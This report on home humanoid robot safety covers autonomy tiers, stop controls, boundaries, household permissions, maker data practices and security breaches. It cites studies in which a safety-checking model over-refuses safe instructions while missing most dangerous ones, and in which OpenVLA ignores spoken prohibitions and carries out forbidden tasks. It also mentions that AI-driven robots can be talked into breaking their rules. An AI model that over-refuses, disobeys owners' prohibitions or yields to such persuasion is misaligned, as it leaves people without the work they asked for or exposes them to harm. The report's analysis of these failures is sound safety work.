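In Lu and colleagues' GuardianBench, the average model rejected about 12% of safe instructions and missed about 70% of dangerous ones. If a robot used such a model to check 20 safe actions a day, it would refuse two or three of them. Owners would probably switch the check off because of these refusals long before they discovered that it missed most dangerous instructions.

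Newer models also made dangerous mistakes in Zhu and colleagues' tests, though those tests included more hazards than ordinary rooms do. An owner can reasonably treat the robot's judgement as an extra check, but not as a replacement for a person in the room.

### What each step up the ladder adds

Some dangers are much the same on every tier. The robot can fall on someone or trap a finger in a drawer whether it or a person chose the task, and its permission settings don't change how hard it falls. Harm from heat, water, chemicals and medicines depends more on the tier, because a person who knows what the robot is doing can often see the mistake coming.

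The examples in this table are hypothetical:

| Tier | Risk it adds | Example | Who might notice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The driver misjudges the scene or the connection fails | The robot backs into a crawling baby outside the camera's view | The driver, or anyone in the room |
| On command | The software misjudges an object or a movement | Told to bring a drink, it fills a cup with scalding water | The person who gave the order |
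| Ask first | Someone approves an action without seeing the scene | The owner, at work, agrees to wiping up a "spill" that is drain cleaner | Whoever reads the request, if it says enough |
| Standing rules | The home has changed since the owner wrote the rule | It starts the evening wash with the cat asleep in the drum | Anyone who happens to be at home |
| Own initiative | The robot does something nobody thought to prevent | It moves a vase of lilies, which are poisonous to cats, to a low shelf | Perhaps nobody until the robot reports it |

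Under direct control, a person decides every movement the robot makes, but that person may have a poor view. In an early press test, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, and SMARTmania reports that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was driving it at the time. A remote operator also can't smell gas or feel that a plate is hot. Distance causes delay too. If pictures and commands together take 0.3 seconds to travel between the home and the operator, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers another 42 cm before an order to stop reaches it. The operator may also be new to the house and not know, as the owner does, that the bathroom door sticks.

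Once the robot works on command, it no longer depends on that connection for each movement, but its software has to recognise what it is handling. For example, bleach gives off a poisonous gas when mixed with an acidic descaler, and the bottles can look alike. An owner who asks for a clean bathroom may not think about which bottles the robot will use, but at least knows the robot is cleaning and can keep the children out or set out the right bottle.

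Under the "ask first" tier, the person approving an action may not be in the room. Someone who says "bring me a drink" is usually nearby, but a request for approval can reach an owner on a train. That owner has to rely on the robot's description of the scene, which comes from the same software that may have misread it. If the robot has mistaken drain cleaner for water, its request will describe the liquid as water. A photograph with the request would help, though different spills can look alike. A robot that looks for chores to propose also has to look around more, and if it walks from room to room to do so, it can trip over the dog before it has asked for any approval.

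Under a standing rule, the owner no longer decides each time whether the robot should act. The owner may have been right to let the robot start the washing machine at eight every evening, but if the cat climbs in one night, its safety depends on the robot checking the drum first. Leaks also become more dangerous, because rules often run while people are out. If a hose slips off a tap while someone is in the kitchen, the floor gets wet, but in an empty flat the water can run until somebody comes home.

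A robot that acts on its own initiative may do things that nobody prepared the house for. People who know that a robot clears glasses will keep their pills away from the glasses, but they can't take precautions against a chore they haven't imagined. The problem grows as robots become more capable. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot extracting individual pills, which would be very useful to someone with stiff fingers. But if a robot with that skill also had permission to tidy, it might pick up a stray pill that a less capable robot would leave on the carpet and put it in the wrong bottle, where it would look as if it belonged.

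Pets are at a disadvantage on every tier because they can't read an announcement or approve a request, and a dog may treat a moving robot as a toy. A person in the room can call the dog away, so the dog's safety depends more on whether someone is there than on the robot's tier.

### Seven harmful errors a year

A small error rate can still produce a good deal of harm if the robot does enough unattended. At 20 unattended actions a day, with one harmful error in every 1,000 actions, the total is:

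20 × 365 × 0.001 = 7.3 harmful errors a year

"Harmful" here covers anything from a chipped cup to a burn. The chance of at least one harmful error in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%, so a family could easily go the whole month without one and conclude that the robot is safe.

The rate of one harmful action in 1,000 is an untested assumption, and today's robots may well do worse. A robot that failed at 44% of its tasks, as Figure's did, would meet that rate only if at most one failure in 440 caused harm and none of its successes did. By the rule of three, a household would need to see about 3,000 actions in a row without harm to show that its robot's rate was no higher. At 20 actions a day, that would take 150 days, and somebody would have to check the results throughout.

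An owner can lower the total in several ways. The next table assumes that a fifth of harmful errors do permanent damage, and that five of the 20 daily actions, such as those involving the stove or cleaning products, cause four-fifths of the harm. These numbers are all invented to show how the calculation works.

| Arrangement | Harmful errors a year | Errors with permanent damage |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 actions, nobody watching | 7.3 | 1.5 |
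| A person stops half the errors in time | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| The robot leaves out the five riskiest actions | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Precautions cut the permanent share to a twentieth | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| All three changes | 0.7 | 0.04 |

Reducing the scope helps most here because the risk is concentrated in a few chores, and the robot still does three-quarters of its work. If every action were equally risky, dropping five would prevent only a quarter of the harm. An owner therefore gains more from identifying the dangerous chores than from using the robot less.

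The figure for supervision probably overstates its benefit. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if a person stopped the same share of the robot's errors, 6.3 a year would remain. Someone standing next to the robot may be better at spotting a tilting saucepan than the testers were at spotting a dangerous line of code, but may also react too late.

Making damage reversible doesn't change the number of errors. A holding box can keep papers from being recycled by mistake, but it can't undo a scald. The estimate in the bottom row is optimistic because it treats the three precautions as independent, when the errors that remain after the first two may be the sudden ones that nobody can undo.

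Households can also come to use a robot more over time. The Danish owners whom Schneiders and colleagues studied cleaned far more often once a robot did the vacuuming. If a household likes its robot and goes from 20 unattended actions a day to 60, the expected number of harmful errors triples to about 22 a year, even though the error rate per action stays the same.

Direct control reduces the total number of harmful errors partly because the robot performs fewer actions. A weekly session with a remote operator might involve 30 actions, or 1,560 a year. If the operator made harmful errors as often as the software, once in 1,000 actions, the household could still expect about 1.6 a year. A good operator would presumably make fewer, especially in an unfamiliar situation, but one who is tired or has a poor view of the stove could make more.

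## Whether boundaries, stop controls and records keep owners in control

In 2026 the German newspaper Die Zeit observed a cleaning session in which a Tau robot tried to clean a chest of drawers that someone had told it to avoid. The robot did not respond to a person until one of the company's founders intervened. A Tau employee controls each robot remotely for the whole visit. The employee may not have received the instruction, may have forgotten it, or may not have recognised the drawers.

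All four views on how much freedom to grant a robot assume that its owner can limit it, stop it and check what it did. Each control has to work even when the person or software running the robot has made a mistake. Tau lets customers put any object off limits and lets anyone present stop the visit, but both depend on getting a message to the operator, and Tau has disabled the robots' microphones.

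### Boundaries on a map and spoken prohibitions

A robot with a map keeps estimating its position and plans routes through the free space. To enforce a no-go zone, its navigation software removes the zone from that space before looking for a route, so it can't plan a route through it. *Don't Do That!* (2025) writes this as X′ = X \ C, where X is the free space, C is the forbidden region and X′ is what remains. The software also discards any destination inside C.

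A spoken instruction such as "leave the chest of drawers alone" may have no separate enforcement. If it is just added to the model's text input, the instruction works only if the model considers it every time it chooses a movement.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) tested whether OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, obeys prohibitions. In a simulated scene with ten possible tasks, the model received prohibitions such as not to put the bowl on the stove. It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and completed no task in the other 25. When told to do a task, it succeeded 78% of the time, so the prohibition had no detectable effect.

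The word "not" changed the model's internal activity, but the goal represented there changed little. This is an extreme case because the researchers used a version trained on ten instructions for that scene, none of them negative. They recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction.

Extra training can make robots much better at following instructions with exclusions, such as putting any food except the chips on a plate. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such training to raise the success rate of π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, from 12.4% to 88.8% on real-world tasks. The model still failed more than one time in ten, and the training covered a chosen set of exclusions, which might not include an owner's new rule about a chest of drawers.

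Robots can also fail to follow spoken directions about where to go. In tests reported in *NORM-Nav* (2026), two earlier navigation systems both followed such directions and reached the goal in only 50% and 60% of runs.

Owners can set boundaries by speaking and still get the reliability of a map. In *Don't Do That!*, a language model translates a spoken prohibition into a short program that defines the forbidden region, and the route planner then avoids that region. The translation may be wrong, but a home robot could show the region on a map for the owner to check before the robot moves, whereas the owner can't check in the same way whether a model will remember a spoken instruction.

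Separate enforcement can also block too much. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a safety filter that overrides a robot's route when it would break a spoken rule. The robot sometimes fails to reach its destination because it perceives the forbidden area as larger than it is, or because the filter keeps intervening even though a safe path exists. This is safer than entering the forbidden area, but an owner who gets tired of it may delete the rule.

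Map boundaries also have weaknesses. If the robot's position estimate is off by 20 cm, the boundary is effectively off by 20 cm too. If somebody moves the chest of drawers, the zone stays where it was. A boundary on the floor may also stop the robot's base but not its arm. Suppose the arm reaches 70 cm, the position estimate can be wrong by 10 cm, and the robot needs 30 cm to stop. The zone would have to extend 110 cm around the chest to keep the robot's hand off it, which could close most of a small bedroom to the robot.

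A better boundary would also surround the chest itself, and the software would check every arm movement against it. The boundary should apply when a human operator is driving the robot too, as NEO's no-go zones do. If Tau's robot had enforced such a boundary, it would not have wiped the drawers even if an operator had told it to.

### A button, a voice command and an app

Owners might stop a robot in three ways:

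| Control | Who can use it | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Anyone within reach, including a guest | The button and the robot's stopping routine | The person has to approach moving arms |
| Voice command | Anyone the robot can hear | Microphones and speech recognition | A vacuum cleaner drowns it out, or the robot doesn't recognise a child's voice |
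| Phone app | Someone with an account, from anywhere | The phone, the network and often the maker's servers | The battery is flat or the connection drops |

An app is usually the slowest way to stop a robot. If someone takes five seconds to unlock a phone and find the button, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s can travel 7 m, which is longer than most living rooms. An app is useful for cancelling a chore from the office but too slow for keeping a robot away from a toddler.

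A spoken stop command works best if a small separate program detects the word "stop" and halts the robot directly. If the command goes to the model that controls the chore, the robot may carry on. Srivastava and Aqlan changed OpenVLA's instruction partway through 285 runs, and the model followed the new instruction in only 35% of them, less often when the change came later. They tested switching tasks rather than stopping, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the same model to do the chore and handle the stop command.

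Tau's remote technicians can put a robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. This keeps the robot from falling on anyone, but the household would first have to get the technicians' attention.

The technicians' own equipment can also fail. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises a reporter's experience with Tau. On the first visit, the robot kept stalling and left before the hour was up. Cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. An operator whose equipment has shut down may be unable to send a stop command, so the robot must be able to stop by itself when it loses the connection.

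In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) interrupted a Unitree G1's connection while it moved small cubes in a factory-style workspace. They did this in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but with so few trials, a failure rate as high as 22% is still plausible.

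The robot also has to stay stopped. In Ding and colleagues' system, it can't move again until a person has dealt with the cause of the stop and confirmed a restart. Without that rule, a scheduled chore could start a home robot moving while someone was still freeing a sleeve from its hand.

### How a robot on two legs stops

Cutting the power makes many machines safe because they come to rest and stay there. But a humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections at the ankles, knees and hips. Without power, its joints can give way, and a body that drops freely falls 0.9 m in about 0.4 seconds, so someone standing next to it would hardly have time to step back.

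A controlled stop keeps the motors on and goes roughly like this:

1. The robot abandons its chore and switches to a separate stopping routine.
2. If one foot is in the air, it puts that foot down where it can support the body.
3. It slows down and balances on both feet.
4. It stands still, or lowers itself to a stable position in which it can safely switch off.
5. It waits for a person to allow it to restart.

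Ding and colleagues measured the mechanical part of the stop at 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. A robot that walks at 1.4 m/s and slows steadily to a halt over one second travels another 70 cm. Braking harder shortens that distance, but stopping too suddenly can make the robot fall.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues trained a stopping routine for the G1 (*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, 2026). It worked in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts starting from a wide range of human movements. On the real robot, it failed in 5 of 90 attempts during the three easiest motions and in 28 of 30 during the hardest. Household chores should involve fewer difficult motions than the dancing, fighting and running in these tests, but even stops during the easiest motions sometimes ended in a fall.

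The system also estimates whether the robot can still stop upright. If not, it switches the motors to a damped mode, so that the joints resist movement while the robot falls. In one simulated test, the strictest version approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed. It also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 stops that would have succeeded, so a robot using it would fall in almost one in ten cases where it could have stayed upright.

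A similar estimate could prevent some of these falls. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that stops the robot before it reaches a position where it can no longer stop safely. A maker could also limit the robot's speed and movements at home so it rarely gets close to such a position.

Whether a robot should release its grip when it is stopped depends on what it is holding. It should keep hold of a kettle but let go of someone's fingers. The household therefore needs a separate way to release the grip, preferably one that works by hand if the software has crashed.

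Even after a successful stop, the robot is less secure than a machine with its power off, because it has to keep balancing. Ding and colleagues note that nobody has established how often the balancing software fails, and that the G1's onboard computer isn't safety-rated, so they don't claim that the robot's part of the stop meets any certified safety level.

### What residents can tell from lights and announcements

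A status light with a few colours can show a robot's current state but not its plans. For example, a guest can see from NEO's ear rings that an Expert is connected, but not that the robot is about to reach for the guest's bag.

People can also misread a robot's stillness. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra directs a G1 robot around a kitchen. The model runs in the cloud, and the robot stands still between movements while it waits for the next decision. Someone might think it had finished and reach past it for a cup just as its arm started moving. A useful light would show whether the robot had finished or was waiting, and would change again shortly before it moved.

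Speech can give more detail by describing the next movement, as in "I'm about to open the top drawer". Under Direct control, only the driver knows what the next movement will be, so the driver has to announce it. Tau's operators can speak through the robot, but describing every movement for an hour would tire them and the household.

A robot's announcement of what it will do can also be false. In Srivastava and Aqlan's test, the robot was told to leave the stove alone but put the bowl on it, so an announcement based on the instruction would have been wrong. Ordinary fault detectors may miss this kind of error because the robot is doing the wrong task well. A detector that measured the model's uncertainty flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs.

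The researchers had more success with a check that compares the goal the robot seems to be pursuing with its current instruction. When they changed the task midway, the check flagged 88% of the runs in which the model didn't follow the new instruction, but also 13% of the runs in which it did. A version that used only camera images and the instruction's text performed about as well, so makers may not need to examine the model's internal activity. For prohibitions, though, the check was no better than a simple rule that looked for the word "not".

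There seem to be no published tests of whether people who live with a humanoid robot can predict its next movement from its lights or speech. An owner can get a rough idea by asking a visitor to guess what the robot will do next.

### What a record can show and what undo can restore

A list of completed chores is a poor record. Tau's second visit to the MIT Technology Review reporter went more smoothly, but the robot still left taps dripping and knocked things over. An entry such as "bathroom cleaned" would have omitted both problems. To explain the incident with the chest of drawers, a record would need to include the original instruction, when the operator received it, what commands the operator sent and when anyone tried to stop the robot.

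For an autonomous robot, the record should also show whether each chore began with an order, an approval, a standing rule or the robot's own choice. It should include refusals and failed attempts, because an owner who sees only successes can't judge whether to grant more freedom.

A robot can record only what it measures. Long and colleagues did not log the real robot's posture during their trials, so they had to infer falls from their software's risk estimates. Similarly, a home robot that knocks a cup off a shelf without detecting it will not record the accident. Pictures taken before and after a chore would help, though they would create a visual record of the home.

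HomeBody builds a digital copy of the kitchen and uses it to remember where objects are when they are out of sight. A home robot could save such a copy before a chore and use it to put things back afterwards. But putting things back doesn't reverse everything that happened in between:

| What the robot did | What undo can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the keys | The keys' position, if the robot recorded it | The train someone missed while looking for them |
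| Threw away a carton of milk | The carton, until the rubbish collection | Any milk the robot poured away |
| Stacked papers from a desk | The papers | Their order, unless the robot recorded each sheet |
| Switched off the freezer | The power | The food that thawed |
| Left a tap running | The closed tap | The ceiling below |

Undoing an action can also go wrong, so the robot should show the owner what it failed to restore instead of just reporting that it has finished.

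### When a clock or presence sensor is wrong

Owners can limit a robot to certain hours or to times when a room is empty, but the limit is only as good as the clock or sensor behind it. Suppose a robot starts 20 chores a day and somebody is in the room one time in ten. If its sensor misses 5% of those people, the robot will start work around someone it hasn't detected about once every ten days:

20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 times a day

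A second sensor with the same miss rate would reduce this to about twice a year if the two failed independently, but they often won't. For example, a motion sensor can miss someone who is asleep, and a camera can miss the same person under a blanket.

The safe response to a faulty sensor depends on the rule. If the robot may vacuum only in an empty room, it should treat the room as occupied, but if it may use the stove only when an adult is at home, it should treat all adults as absent. An owner who goes out and leaves a phone on the kitchen table could still register as being at home, so the stove rule should require a recent response from an adult, not just a phone signal.

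People can also come in after a chore has started, so the robot has to keep checking for them. A time limit should apply to when a chore finishes as well as when it starts. Otherwise, a robot allowed to clean until six in the morning might begin a half-hour job at ten to six. If its clock is an hour slow after a power cut, it will actually start at ten to seven and still be working when the children come down for breakfast at seven.

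### Controls to test on the first day

Each tier needs at least the controls in its own row of the table and in all the rows above it. An owner should run the tests with soft objects on a clear floor, keep children and pets out of the room, and stand far enough away that the robot can't fall on anyone.

These tests can reveal a missing or badly set up control, but not a rare fault. A robot that fails a test in the first row isn't ready to use at any tier. Failing a test in a later row is a reason to keep the robot on the tier before.

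| Tier | Minimum controls | First-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Boundaries that also bind the driver; a stop button on the robot; a safe stop if the connection drops; a light that shows when a driver is connected | Ask the driver to enter a closed-off room. Press stop while the robot is walking slowly. In a separate test, switch off the Wi-Fi. The robot should stay out of the room, stop without falling both times, and wait for permission to restart. |
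| On command | A voice stop that doesn't depend on the model doing the chore; limits on what the arm may touch; a way to release the grip | Have each member of the household say "stop" with a tap running. Ask the robot to fetch a sock from a forbidden shelf. Release a soft toy from its hand. |
| Ask first | No movement towards a chore without approval; a record of proposals and answers | Leave a sock on the floor and ignore the robot's proposal for an hour. The sock should still be there, and the record should show that nobody answered. |
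| Standing rules | Limits on hours and presence that the robot checks throughout the chore; a safe response to sensor faults; one control that pauses every rule | Set a chore for an empty room, then sit there without moving. Repeat the test with the presence sensor unplugged. The robot shouldn't start either time. Pause all rules and check that the next chore doesn't start. |
| Own initiative | Announcements of the next action, with a veto window where the owner wants one; a record of how things were; undo for reversible chores | Photograph five objects, let the robot tidy them, then ask it to undo the work. Compare the result with the photograph, and the record with what you saw. |

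## Who else can command the robot or see through it

A permission that one owner grants affects everyone else in the home, and other people may be able to use it. A partner can order a chore that the owner would have refused. The maker's staff may watch recordings of a guest who never agreed to be recorded. A thief who has the owner's password may be able to command the robot from another country.

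### Households that disagree

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet… but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, asked 15 American households to design a shared robot that respected their privacy. The 36 participants, aged 3 to 67, came in groups of two to four to a laboratory that resembled a living room. There they met Temi, a wheeled touchscreen robot that a researcher openly controlled. They marked on their own floor plans where it could go and discussed scenarios such as a robot overhearing plans for a surprise party while it collected the bins.

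Members of the same household sometimes couldn't agree on which rooms to open to the robot. One mother suggested sending the robot to her children's rooms to check on them, and her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off. The mother then wondered who should be able to switch it on again. In another household, a woman worried that someone could leave the robot recording and later watch what a housemate had done all day.

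Most participants wanted each person to have a separate profile that the others couldn't open. About half the households wanted to restrict guests, for example with a "guest mode" in which the robot takes no orders from visitors unless a resident agrees. Six of the eight households with children discussed parental controls. Parents of young children favoured blocking them from talking with the robot, while parents of older children wanted to approve sensitive tasks and review their children's conversations with it. Those reviews would leave teenagers little privacy from their parents.

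Almost every household also asked for a physical control, such as an off switch, a lens cover or removable storage. Several people compared the robot to their smart speakers, saying they didn't believe the speakers had stopped listening until they unplugged them. A lens cover also helps in a shared home, because a partner with administrative permission can't open it remotely.

The participants were mostly white and well educated, and they met the robot only once, so the study is better evidence of what people argue about than of how many would use these features. Some said they wouldn't own a robot that needed so much managing.

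### When somebody else bought the robot

A relative or a hospital may pay for a robot that an older person lives with. Robohub asked readers in *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) whether the buyer's identity should affect what such a robot decides. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of María, whose son Matthew pays for her robot. If paying made him the only administrator, he could turn the robot's health alerts back on whenever she turned them off.

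People may also assume that a robot works for somebody else. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed 200 people four short videos of a client, a human coach and a robot on a screen. The robot used data from the client's activity tracker to infer exercise and, in one case, possible sexual activity, then shared this with the coach. The videos differed in how much the robot explained to the client beforehand, whether it asked permission to share, and whether it spoke without a prompt from the coach.

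| Explained beforehand | Asked permission | Spoke unprompted | Privacy rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | No | Yes | 2.77 |
| A lot | No | No | 2.94 |
| Little | Yes | No | 4.17 |
| A lot | Yes | Yes | 4.75 |

The two robots that asked permission scored about 1.6 points higher on average than the two that didn't. Speaking unprompted made no significant difference. The second result is less certain, because the researchers tested only four of the eight possible combinations and couldn't separate the effect of speaking unprompted from the effect of explaining and asking together. The participants were also judging what a robot said in a video, and might feel differently about one that opened their drawers.

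Nobody in the videos said who owned the robot, but 97 of the 200 thought it belonged to the coach and 86 to a third party. Only six thought it belonged to the client alone. Ninety-nine wanted the robot to ask only in private beforehand, 100 wanted it to ask both then and during the session, and one wanted it to ask only during the session. The timing would matter in María's home too, because if the robot asked in front of Matthew whether it could tell him about a missed tablet, the question itself would reveal it.

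### A role for each person

Makers could separate ownership from use by giving each person a role. The roles below are examples that a family could adjust. Everyone, including the child and the guest, can stop the robot.

| Person | May ask for | May see through the robot | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult resident | Any chore within the agreed scope | Shared rooms, if the people there know | Their own profile; shared rules with another adult |
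| Child | A short list of harmless chores | Nothing | Nothing |
| Guest | Chores that a resident has opened to guests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Visiting carer | Care tasks during the visit | What the task needs, during the visit | Nothing |
| Relative elsewhere | What the resident has agreed to | What the resident has agreed to | Nothing alone |
| Remote operator | Nothing beyond the booked chore | The rooms needed for it, during the session | Nothing |

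The robot then has to work out who is speaking. Many of Li and colleagues' participants suggested recognising faces, voices or fingerprints, though this means giving the robot more personal data to protect the rest. When it isn't sure, it can treat the speaker as a guest. This annoys any adult it fails to recognise, but it reduces the risk of giving a child unrestricted use of the kitchen.

The robot also has to apply a person's role when it passes their order to another device, since a Matter lock can't identify who gave the robot the order. If a child who isn't allowed to unlock the front door asks the robot to do it, the robot has to check the child's permissions rather than its own.

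When two adults disagree about a private room or a recording, the robot can defer to the one who refuses. This gives either adult a veto. That seems right for a bedroom, but it could be unfair in a kitchen if one of them depends on the robot to cook, and no setting will resolve that conflict.

Changes to administrative permission need more protection because they can undo every other limit. A maker could require somebody to hold down a button on the robot before it accepts a new user or a wider scope. This would stop a remote intruder who has the right password, but not a partner or a cleaner. The robot could therefore also require a second adult's approval, which would stop one partner from secretly allowing its cameras into the other's study.

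A second approver doesn't help if one partner can bully the other into agreeing, and a person who lives alone may have nobody to ask. For that person, a one-day delay with a warning on every linked phone might work instead. After a separation, whoever still lives with the robot needs to be able to remove the other person's access without their consent, perhaps by fully resetting the robot at home. Nobody should ever need a second person's approval to reduce what the robot may record.

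### What Tau's and 1X's staff can see

People other than the operator who drives a Tau robot may also see a customer's home. According to KTVU, supervisors and support staff can view footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and Tau's engineers and data-processing contractors also have access. The live picture goes only to a station on Tau's premises, but The Gadgeteer reports that people can open saved video off-site.

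Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for it to be deleted, and keeps service records, including anything that went wrong, for seven years. Customers give Tau a perpetual licence to the footage that continues after they close their account. Tau trains its models on the video without blurring faces. It promises not to run facial recognition on the video or sell personal information, but says it can't "un-train" a model already trained on a visit. A deletion request is therefore most useful right after the clean.

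The client who booked the visit agrees to all of this, but a flatmate who walks in halfway through is recorded too. The flatmate can stop the visit, but KTVU describes deletion as something a client requests, so the flatmate may have to persuade the client to ask for it.

Tau has a strong reason to keep what it records. Robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to PYMNTS, and Mediafax reports that Tau's robots cleaned more than 50 San Francisco homes in the first month.

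People who prepare recordings for training can also leak them. In 2020 workers in Venezuela labelled pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba, then posted at least 15 of them in social media groups. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that these included pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet. According to SMARTmania, the testers had agreed to the data collection, and both iRobot and the labelling company called the sharing a breach of contract. Tau gives its labelling company view-only access, which makes copying harder but may not prevent workers from taking screenshots, which is the form in which the Roomba pictures reached the magazine.

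An Expert from 1X can hear through NEO as well as see, according to BGR, so a guest's conversation may reach an employee even if the software blurs the guest's face. Blurring may also protect people less than it used to. *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (anlen and Ivens, 2026) argues that AI has overturned the assumption that nobody can recover a blurred face. The protection also depends on whether 1X blurs the stored recording or only the picture the Expert sees.

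TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's promise that it doesn't sell training data or use it to build a profile of the owner. Unless the owner opts out, the whole household's data is shared. Even with sharing off, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers while it works by itself, though SMARTmania reports that 1X isn't supposed to store it there.

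1X's privacy policy, which covers its website rather than NEO's cameras, sets no fixed period for keeping data. 1X reserves the right to give personal information to the police and to a buyer of the company. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer consulted by TechRadar, warns that a subpoena or search warrant could force the release of recordings that owners consider private.

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 39% called it awful and a breach of privacy, 47% were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 6% were happy to let it train. The respondents chose to take part and follow a technology site, so they are probably keener on gadgets than most people.

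Other makers' promises may be weaker. In *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, Schneier relays a report that the Chinese company Ecovacs reserves the right to keep using recordings that owners have deleted in its app.

### Looking for chores means watching the home

A robot that acts only on command can keep its cameras off until someone gives it a job, but one that looks for chores, such as a wet towel to pick up, must look into rooms where nobody has asked for anything. Amazon tells owners of Astro, its wheeled home robot, that the robot may turn up in places they haven't sent it.

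Suppose a robot makes circuits of a five-room home during 16 hours of each day, and spends two minutes looking around each room on every circuit. The average delay between a new chore appearing and the robot finding it is half the time between circuits.

| Arrangement | Looking for chores, per day | Average delay before it notices |
|---|---|---|
| On command | None | It doesn't look |
| A standing rule to check one room each evening | 2 minutes | Up to a day |
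| A circuit every four hours | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| A circuit every half hour | 320 minutes | 15 minutes |

A robot has to watch twice as much to notice chores twice as quickly. The last two rows apply equally to Ask first and Own initiative, because a robot has to see the towel before it can propose hanging it up. An owner who chooses Ask first for privacy gains control over what the robot does, but the robot watches just as much.

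The robot also needs a memory, because it can better judge whether somebody has finished with a glass if it knows how long the glass has stood there and what that person usually does at that hour. Patel and Chernova's simulated robots learned from weeks of such routines. In *Position*, Zou, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue that a trade-off between privacy and usefulness is inevitable once AI systems perceive continuously instead of waiting for prompts.

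A maker can reduce the trade-off by having the robot process its pictures on board, delete them within minutes and keep only a note such as "glass, low table, 22:10". Months of such notes would still show when people drink, sleep and go away. Li and colleagues recommend motion sensors for routine operation and a spoken wake word before the cameras come on. That would suit a robot that waits for orders, but one that followed the recommendation strictly could hardly look for chores, because a motion sensor can't recognise a towel.

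### Security failures since 2024

In May 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted insults through the robots' speakers, the Australian broadcaster ABC later reported. Ecovacs blamed stolen login details and promised a security update.

A much larger exposure came to light in early 2026. A researcher could access live camera feeds, microphones and floor plans from thousands of household robots, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) says up to 7,000 robots in American homes were affected, whereas The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) says the robots were in homes worldwide. The details match a flaw in the Romo, a vacuum made by the Chinese company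 DJI. DJI said it fixed the problem with two updates in February 2026.

Two other cases involved Unitree, whose robots have arms or legs. Flaws in four models, including the G1 humanoid, let researchers take full control of a robot, and an attack could have spread from one robot to others nearby. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had fixed most of the flaws. Earlier that year, researchers found what looked like a built-in way to access the cameras and controls of Unitree's Go1 robot dogs.

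The US government cited the 2026 exposure and both Unitree cases to justify an import restriction, so it had a reason to choose severe cases. None of the reports describes an intruder using a robot to injure somebody or open a door. People may also be able to persuade an AI-driven robot to break its rules, which is another reason to enforce the important ones in separate software.

### What a stolen account could do

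1X's product page for NEO lists two cameras, four microphones and a carrying capacity of 25 kg. The owner can drive NEO remotely, so a thief with the account password might be able to do the same, unless 1X requires more than the password.

The next table assumes that the account works from anywhere and that the robot makes no further checks. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| Highest tier in use | What a thief could add | Why nobody might notice |
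|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Drive the robot round the house | Nobody is at home to see its lights |
| On command | Order chores without having to steer | Each person thinks another gave the order |
| Ask first | Approve the robot's proposals | The record shows the owner's account |
| Standing rules | Leave a rule that runs every week | It looks like the family's other rules |
| Own initiative | Hide misuse among unprompted chores | Everyone expects the robot to move unasked |

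Remote driving, which is in the lowest tier, may be the most useful feature for a burglar, and an owner who never uses it should turn it off. The higher tiers make misuse last longer and harder to spot, and they leave more data to steal. If the robot in the earlier example kept 30 days of video from its half-hourly circuits, a thief would get 160 hours of it. Keeping only one day of video would reduce that to a little over five hours.

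A thief could do the most damage with administrative permission, which would let them remove the no-go zones, delete the record and add a second account that still worked after the owner changed the password. If the robot controlled other devices in the home, as the NEO head does in the video that Koetsier describes, the thief might also be able to control the heating and the front door. Requiring someone to press a button on the robot would block most of this.

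Someone who breaks into the maker's servers can reach thousands of homes at once, however carefully each family has chosen its settings. Limits stored on the robot would still hold, as long as the servers can't rewrite them.

### Cybersecurity and import rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, sets security requirements for connected products, which would normally include home robots. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, ship them with secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The design requirements generally don't apply to robots sold before that date, but the reporting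 duty does.

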